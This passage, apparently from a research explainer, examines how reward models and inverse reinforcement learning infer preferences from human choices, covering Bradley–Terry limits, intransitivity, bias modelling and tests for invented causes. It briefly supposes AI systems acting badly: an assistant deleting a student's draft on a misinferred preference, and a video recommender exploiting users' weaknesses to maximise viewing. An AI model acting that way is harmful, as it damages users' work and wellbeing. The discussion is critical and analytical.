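Other studies look for features in the comparisons themselves. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven data sets and found that a small number of interpretable features account for most of the predictable pattern in people's choices. They distinguish the preferences a data set can measure from those annotators express. For example, if all the answers in a data set are equally funny, it can't show whether annotators like jokes, and how the reward model scores jokes must depend on something other than those comparisons.

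A feature of an answer can predict which answer annotators preferred without being the reason they preferred it. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for such features in RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. In the questions about safety, an apologetic refusal was a nearly perfect sign of the preferred answer, with an odds ratio of 161. People may have wanted the refusal and not cared about the apology. The analysis shows which shortcuts a reward model could learn from the data, but not whether any model uses them.

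*RewardExplainer* (2026) has the opposite limitation. It examined how one reward model scored 50 pairs of answers and found six suspicious patterns, including higher scores for redundant detail, prestigious language and numerical statements of uncertainty. These patterns are in the model's scores, and annotators may or may not have the same preferences.

Showing that Bradley–Terry causes any of these features would take a different experiment, in which researchers train the same network on the same comparisons with another choice model and check whether the feature disappears.

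### Is Bradley–Terry good enough?

Bradley–Terry is still the usual model of human comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, an overview from October 2026, describes it as a key step in both reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The main argument for keeping it is that a reward model often only has to rank answers correctly. If a chatbot writes 16 answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, it doesn't matter whether that score is ahead by 0.1 or 10. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes this case and proves that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts annotators' choices well enough will also mostly rank answers correctly by their true reward. The size of the gap does matter in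 reinforcement learning, though, because a larger bonus makes an answer more likely. The argument also assumes that the comparisons reflect a true reward. In the example with answer C, the model got the order of A and B wrong even with unlimited data.

Developers can also try to clean the data instead of changing the model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, accepts that human preferences are often intransitive and uses Bradley–Terry as a smooth approximation. Its developers look for cycles and near ties before these dominate training. They combined human annotators, language models and a search for similar examples, which raised agreement on subjective questions from 76% with human annotators alone to 84%. Cleaning helps if the cycles come from careless mistakes, but if the cycles come from real disagreement, it may remove evidence of what some people want.

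The alternative is a model that predicts the winner of each pair without giving every answer a single score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes one such method, Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies and looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Bradley–Terry scores the three answers equally, so it would not penalize a chatbot for always giving A, even though annotators would always prefer C to A.

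How much this would help depends on how often people's preferences about chatbot answers really form cycles, and there is little direct evidence of that. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured cycles in comparisons of long answers, but the judges were AI models rather than people. The rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Chawla and colleagues also studied AI judges when they found more inconsistency than noise could explain. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) treats transitivity as generally a sign of a better judge, partly because no curated data set of intransitive human preferences exists.

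Disagreement between people is a stronger reason to drop the assumption, since three types of people, each with consistent preferences, were enough to produce a cycle. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* argues that Bradley–Terry wastes data in such a case, because it would be valid only for one person's judgments. A method that allows cycles could use the judgments of everyone.

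Such a method would also correct the error that answer C caused. Since A beats both B and C 60% of the time, the game's winning policy is to always give A, however many poor imitations of B the data contain. But the game doesn't account for how strongly people prefer an answer, so the solution is still A even if 40% of annotators prefer B by 10 units and the rest prefer A by 1.

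## How can invented causes be detected and avoided?

An invented cause can fit the existing data perfectly, so detecting one usually requires data on choices made under different conditions. Researchers can also make invented causes less likely by changing the choice model, for example to allow for mistakes, but the new model may then misclassify some sound choices as mistakes.

### Checking for consistency first

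Analysts can sometimes rule out a Bradley–Terry model before fitting it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the model can represent a set of comparisons only if each option can be assigned a positive number so that the odds in every pair equal the ratio of the two options' numbers. The three legislative districts described earlier fail this condition.

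Observed win rates never match these ratios exactly, so an analyst needs to know how large a mismatch could arise by chance. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, built a test that estimates how far the win rates are from the nearest Bradley–Terry model. With $n$ options and $k$ comparisons of each pair, the smallest departure that any test can reliably detect is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nk}$, so quadrupling the comparisons per pair halves it.

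Larger menus are much harder to check. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that any general test of this independence with low worst-case error needs a number of choices that grows exponentially with the number of options. Twenty products form 190 pairs but more than a million menus of two or more. In practice, the analyst has to test for a particular departure from independence, such as a decoy effect.

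A failed test doesn't show whether the cause is a bias, disagreement between people or a change of mind. A passed test can also mislead, because data can pass even when no person has compared any answers. Suppose a developer takes every preferred answer from a strong language model and every rejected answer from a weak one, drawing the two independently. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry always fits such data. An answer that the strong model gives three times as often as the weak one gets a score of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$.

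Pukdee and colleagues also show that the fit weights each pair in proportion to how often it appears in the data. This suggests another check: refitting the model with different weights. If the model is correct, the scores should stay the same apart from random error. In the earlier example of answers A and B and a poor imitation of B, the model scores B above A when all pairs are equally common, but it would score A higher if nearly all the comparisons were between A and B.

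### Changing the menu or how it looks

Predicting choices from new menus is a stronger test, as long as the new menus remove the suspected cause. In the shop that always displays a decoy beside its premium goods, 100 purchases without the decoys would probably be enough to show the error, because the model's prediction would be about three standard errors too high.

The data on legislative districts that Bower and Balzano used provide a natural version of this test, because people had compared some districts in pairs and ranked larger sets. Twenty pairs appeared in both kinds of data. In four of them, the district that usually won the direct comparison usually ranked below the other in the larger sets. Chance or differences between the groups of respondents could explain some of these reversals, but they are still a reason for caution about using scores from pairs to predict longer rankings.

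An analyst can also change something that should not matter and see whether the inferred weight changes. Makur and Singh mention that ignoring home advantage in sport can bias estimates of teams' skill. Suppose two teams are equally good and the home side wins 60% of the time. If one team hosts nine games out of ten, it wins 58% overall, and the Bradley–Terry model rates it 0.32 higher. If the teams host equally often, the difference disappears. An analyst can likewise swap the order of two chatbot answers, or of two products in a survey.

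If the weight moves, something other than a fixed utility is affecting the choices. That is not always a bias, because people may have learned something from the change being tested, as they could about the kitchen from seeing frog's legs on the menu. The test also covers only the changes that someone thought to make. A shop that varies the order of its products but never removes the decoys could find a stable taste for premium goods even if the decoys were producing it.

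### Trying the method on simulated people

An analyst who can't rearrange the menus can still test a method by simulating people who have known preferences but don't choose the way the method assumes, then checking what it infers. Chan and colleagues did this with biased planners, and Sugawara and Katahira did it with simulated people who repeat choices out of habit. If the method finds a learning bias in simulated people who have none, finding one in real people is weak evidence that they have it.

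The simulated people don't have to be realistic. *value learning for irrational toy models* describes an agent with three preference orderings. It takes an action if at least two of the orderings put that action first, and otherwise chooses at random. With the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, it always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, but it picks at random when all three are available. Bradley–Terry fails here, as it did for the perfectly circular judge. Mixtures of hidden types fail again too, even though three rankings really do produce these choices, because a mixture follows one ranking at a time and this agent takes a vote among all three.

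This kind of test can show that a method is able to invent a cause, but not that it did so in a particular data set. The test's value also depends on the rival choice model. The simulations by Chawla and colleagues included no chooser who followed a circular rule.

### How much would have to be missing?

Benac and colleagues' method, which they used on intensive-care records, gives a different kind of warning by measuring the smallest adjustments to the reward, one for each patient's stay, that would make the recorded decisions look nearly optimal. The analyst has to fix the form of the adjustments in advance, because otherwise the method could make them look tiny by multiplying them by a large number elsewhere in the model.

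In a simulated navigation task, a hidden fact determined whether the traveller went left or right at a fork. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) matched 68% of the decisions near the fork, and the adjustments raised this to 99.6%. The average size of the adjustments roughly tracked how much information was missing. It was 1.2 with one fork, 1.1 when one hidden fact governed two forks, and 2.7 when each of the two forks depended on a separate fact.

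The adjustments can also show where to look for missing information. In a simulated cancer treatment with 30 monthly decisions, Benac and colleagues hid everything except the date. Standard IRL then failed mainly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest adjustments appeared near those months. An analyst with real records could ask doctors what they had considered at the points with the largest adjustments.

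But the adjustments measure missing information only if the experts chose well. According to Benac and colleagues, whether an unexplained decision counts as a mistake or a gap in the records depends on whether the analyst trusts the records or the doctors more. A large adjustment is a reason to distrust the inferred reward in either case, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

### When the learner chooses the menus

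These tests work only if the data include choices that could contradict the model, and a learner that controls the menus may never offer the ones that would produce such choices. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An assistant is certain that A is worthless but doesn't know whether B or C is better. It offers B and C, the person takes B, and the assistant concludes that B is best. If it offered A and B, the person would choose A, which would expose the error. But the assistant expects to gain nothing by offering A, so it keeps offering B and C.

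The simplest protection is to choose a small share of the menus at random. If the shop removed the decoys for one customer in 50, it would have 100 informative purchases after 5,000 sales.

Choosing which kind of feedback to ask for can also improve the inference. Ghosal and colleagues describe a robot that learns how unreliable a person's demonstrations are and asks for comparisons instead, so the reward it infers is closer to what the person intended. However, a robot that stops asking for demonstrations also stops learning about the mistakes people make in them.

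### Adding a known bias

Fitting the amount of noise, as Ghosal and colleagues did, is the mildest change to a choice model. In a podcast interview, Daniel Filan suggested to the AI researcher Rohin Shah that Boltzmann rationality might be a sensible choice because there are so many possible biases and it assumes so little. Shah mostly agreed, but said that if people made the same mistake every time, the model would have to attribute it to chance, like a coin that always lands tails. More likely, he said, the model would "invent some explanation" in which people wanted the bad result.

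The alternative is to write the bias into the model, as Evans and colleagues did with temptation and false beliefs. Two methods from 2025 do this for attention and memory.

Attention-aware inverse planning, a method by Banerjee and colleagues, assumes that drivers leave some objects out of their mental picture of the road, as the driver who overlooked ice did. The more useful a picture is for driving well and the fewer objects it contains, the more likely the driver is to use it. The method also includes the driver's bias towards noticing or overlooking each kind of object, and it looks for the biases that make the observed drives most probable.

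Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers, with 125 drives each. The method recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but biases about parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car is so serious that even a driver who tends to overlook them usually has reason to take them into account, so the bias rarely shows. With simulated drivers in scenes from real traffic, the method needed at least 12 minutes of driving to reach a stable estimate.

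Banerjee and colleagues supplied the true reward, so these results show only that the method can measure a bias when the goal is already known. They don't show that it can distinguish a driver who overlooks ice from one who enjoys sliding on it. The researchers leave inferring the reward and the bias together to future work.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model people who act sensibly on faulty memories. In one simulation, a person is in a T-shaped maze where an object in a room at the bottom shows which arm holds the reward, but at every step the person may forget having seen it. With perfect memory, the person looks once and goes straight to the arm with the reward. If the chance of forgetting is 70%, the person goes back to look again, and if it is 100%, the person doesn't look at all and guesses. A model that assumes perfect memory could easily infer, wrongly,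 that the person goes back because they like the room, or guesses because they have no preference between the arms.

Zhu and colleagues estimate a person's chance of forgetting from their movements. After 100 steps, the estimate was off by an average of 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. But different levels of memory can look alike for a while. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the method also rated 0.6 as plausible for some time. They then trained an assistant that used these estimates. It rarely interrupted people with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones where to go.

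All of these people were simulated with the same model of memory that the method assumes. The method was also given the goal and the layout of the maze, so only the rate of forgetting was uncertain.

Building the wrong bias into a preference model can be worse than leaving biases out. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A model that assumes the student's only bias is a preference for immediate rewards may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

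### Learning the choice model from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner instead of guessing the bias. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem shows that this is impossible without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the analyst knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

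In the interview with Filan, Shah admitted that he couldn't formally define "the same way". In the code, it meant using one neural network for every task and relying on such networks' tendency to learn simple rules. Filan proposed lottery tickets as a source of known rewards, since two tickets should be worth exactly twice as much as one. That follows from expected utility theory, but people who overweight small chances might value the tickets differently, so even this known reward depends on a choice model.

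The experiment used mazes on a 14-by-14 grid, with rewards on seven squares. The simulated people were either unbiased or had one of five biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and Shah and colleagues tested each kind with and without random noise. They scored every method in two ways: by how much of the possible reward an agent earned when it pursued the inferred reward, and by how well the method predicted people's moves after the walls had changed. The table averages over all 12 kinds of people:

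| Method | Share of possible reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal choices | 67% | 59% |
| Assume Boltzmann-rational choices | 80% | 59% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 60% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86% | 61% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from scratch | 3% | 69% |

Learning the planner did help, but in the last row, the method that best predicted behaviour in changed mazes inferred an almost worthless reward. A planner and a reward function can together fit the observed behaviour even when both are wrong, as with the reversed Alice, who wants the opposite of what she seems to want. They can also predict moves correctly in a new maze. A test on new menus can therefore expose a wrong reward when the planner is fixed, but not when the planner can compensate for it.

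Starting from an optimal planner prevented this, but it is a rather loose way to assume that people are nearly rational. Filan pointed out that its effect depends on how long training lasts and how large each adjustment is. A direct penalty for moving away from optimal planning would be easier to control, and Shah agreed that it seemed a better approach.

Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because neural networks plan imprecisely. With simulated people who had no biases or noise, an exact planning algorithm led to 98% of the possible reward, while the two learning methods reached about 87%. They conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases, but their full results support that conclusion only for people without noise. With noise, the exact algorithm averaged 48% and the learning methods 92% and 86%. Both learning methods also assume that people plan the same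 way from one task to the next, which may not hold for real people.

### Letting utility depend on the menu

For choices between pairs, Bower and Balzano built a simpler remedy. Their salient-feature model assumes that people compare two options only on the features where the options differ most. The rest of the formula is Bradley–Terry. Suppose three laptops have these scores for speed, screen and battery, and that a buyer cares equally about all three:

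| Laptop | Speed | Screen | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

All three laptops have the same total, but A and B differ most in speed, which favours A; B and C in screen, which favours B; and C and A in battery life, which favours C. If the buyer looks at only one feature, the favoured laptop wins each comparison 88% of the time, so the model reproduces the circle of preferences without adding three types of buyer.

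In simulations where people chose this way, the salient-feature model got closer to the true weights as the number of comparisons grew, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the same features did not. Bower and Balzano then fitted both models to 5,150 human comparisons of legislative districts and used them to predict how people ranked larger sets. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The salient-feature model did better on six of seven test sets and averaged 0.35, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary model.

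Context doesn't explain all of this gain. A neural network that gives each district one fixed score, whatever the comparison, averaged 0.28, so about half of the gain could come from a more flexible formula for the score. In a second data set, where people judged which of two shoes was more comfortable, pointy, open or sporty, the salient-feature model predicted no better than the ordinary one.

To use the model, the analyst must also specify how people pick out features. In 2019, Seshadri and colleagues proposed a model of context that doesn't use features, but Bower and Balzano note that it can't predict choices between new items. Pukdee and colleagues list later attempts by Tatli and colleagues in 2024 and Zhang and colleagues in 2025 to avoid assuming transitivity.

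### Inventing a bias instead

A model that includes biases can make the opposite error and attribute a real preference to bias. Suppose 60% of a shop's customers would choose the premium version of a product without a decoy, and the decoy raises this to 61%, a shift as small as the one in the supermarket wine data. An analyst who has read about the pen experiment assumes that decoys add ten points, subtracts them to get 51%, and concludes that customers hardly care about premium goods. But the decoy added only one point, so the other nine points the analyst subtracted were real preference.

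The data can't correct this if the decoy is always on display, because they reveal only the sum of the preference and the decoy effect. The salient-feature model has the same problem. A buyer may ignore a small difference in battery life because it is too small to matter, but the model treats this as a distortion because it assumes that the ranking based on all features is what people really want.

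In the example of the doctors whose records omit blood pressure, this error could harm patients. An analyst who treats the doctors' unexplained choices as mistakes might build a system that recommends the usual treatment to everyone, including the patients with low blood pressure who need the other one.

More flexible models leave more room for such errors. When Shah and colleagues let their method learn the planner and the rewards from scratch, nothing stopped it from encoding much of what people wanted in the planner instead of the rewards. Starting from an optimal planner protects real preferences, because the method then needs evidence from the data to infer a bias. It also brings back some of the original problem, since the method will again explain a mistake as a preference first.

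### Who decides what is a mistake?

Deciding whether behavior reflects a preference or a mistake requires a normative assumption, and people who build preference models often make one without noticing. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, point out that programmers make one when they correct "obvious" errors in the data. Other assumptions, such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting is angry and not enjoying it, are so widely shared that nobody thinks to write them down. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list of these assumptions would be far too complicated to write by hand.

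The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that anyone who interprets other people must assume they are mostly rational. An interpreter of an unknown language has to work out what the speakers mean and what they believe at the same time, and any reading of their words can be made to fit by assuming they hold strange enough beliefs. Davidson's answer, known as the principle of charity, was to interpret people so that most of their beliefs come out true and consistent. Mistakes can then be understood as exceptions. He compared the transitivity of preferences to the rule that if one thing is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. Just as numbers that broke this rule would not be measurements of length, choices without any consistent pattern would not reveal preferences.

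Daniel Dennett argued that we predict what people will do by treating them as rational and asking what they ought to believe and want in their situation. He called this the intentional stance, and held that to have beliefs and desires is to be predictable in this way. Stephen Stich objected that we also understand people who are being irrational, such as a boy at a lemonade stand who gives the wrong change. Dennett replied that when someone's reasoning breaks down, there may be no exact answer to what they believe, and we have to explain the mistake by how the brain works. On this view, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may have no hidden ranking for a better method to find.

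The principle of charity, which assumes that people are mostly rational, is a good reason to reject the reversed Alice, who fails at everything she wants. But it does little to support Boltzmann rationality, because mostly rational people can still make the same mistake every week. It also doesn't settle many individual cases. For example, a guest who leaves the last apple may be polite or may have misjudged how hungry she is, and she is mostly rational either way.

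Another philosopher, Richard Grandy, proposed instead that we attribute to people the beliefs and mistakes that we would have in their place. This fits Alice's case better, since most of us have put off a task that matters. But it makes the interpreter the standard, and an interpreter may recognise a familiar bias more easily than an unfamiliar custom.

Some economists doubt that correcting for people's mistakes would reveal underlying preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argued in 2016 that attempts to remove biases from people's choices assume a rational agent inside each person, whose preferences would emerge without psychological interference. In the shop, that would mean every customer has a settled preference between the premium and plain versions before seeing the shelf. Some customers may form one only when they look at the options, and an analyst would then need a separate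 reason to give more authority to the choice they make without a decoy.

### Keeping several answers, or asking

One cautious response is to keep every plausible reward function and do only what is acceptable under all of them. For example, the manufacturer can add degrees of premium finish at a cost to the buyer of 0.40 each. If the sales data are compatible with a value of either 0 or 0.68 per degree, a cautious manufacturer adds none. This avoids adding ten useless degrees of finish, but if buyers do value the finish at 0.68, they miss a net benefit of 0.28 for each degree that could have been added.

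The set of hypotheses also has to include the true one. An assistant could consider both that Alice cares about her task and that she doesn't, but if it assumes optimal choice plus noise, six days of waiting could still make it nearly certain that she doesn't care. It would need to consider several choice models as well as several reward functions. An assistant that excluded nothing would have to keep every reward function and could not act on any of them, so somebody has to judge which mistakes are plausible.

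In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel proposed a stricter rule, under which economists count A as better than B only if people never choose B when A is available, however the options are presented. Economists then don't have to decide which presentation reveals the true preference, and they can exclude choices that people made after misunderstanding the facts. But because real choices are noisy, people sometimes choose almost every option, so the rule may leave most options unranked.

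The other cautious response is to rely on what people say they want, preferably after they have had time to think. An assistant could tell a customer that people buy the premium version more often when it is shown beside a poor imitation, and ask whether the customer still wants it. Gorman and Armstrong favour learning values directly over learning biases first and then using them to infer values from behaviour, because knowing someone's biases can also help a system exploit that person.

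They illustrate this with a simulated service that picks a video for a user each day. Five numbers describe what the user enjoys, and five describe which tricks, such as cliffhangers, keep the user watching. One system knew all ten numbers and tried to get users to finish each video. Users finished 77% of the videos, but their average score was −2.4, meaning they were worse off than if they had done something else. Another system with the same knowledge chose the videos users would enjoy most. Users finished only 46% of them, but their average score was about +3.

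Both systems in this comparison knew the same biases, so the harm depends on the goal as well as the knowledge. Among the systems that tried to maximise viewing, the one that started with only the users' preferences did the least harm at first, but it got worse as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched. Asking people for their values at the start would therefore offer little lasting protection if the system kept learning from their behaviour and its goal stayed the same.

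Stated judgements have their own drawbacks. Gorman and Armstrong note that people often don't say what they really want, and that Netflix began with users' ratings but found their viewing behaviour more useful for its business. Behaviour can mislead too. In a study they describe, some clicks came from people who couldn't find what they were looking for, so a system that maximised clicks would have made the search more frustrating. Asking takes time, and the wording of a question can influence the answer just as the arrangement of a shelf can influence a purchase. Some people also defend a choice because they have already made it. A customer who hears about the decoy and keeps the premium version may like it, or may not want to admit that the shelf had any effect.
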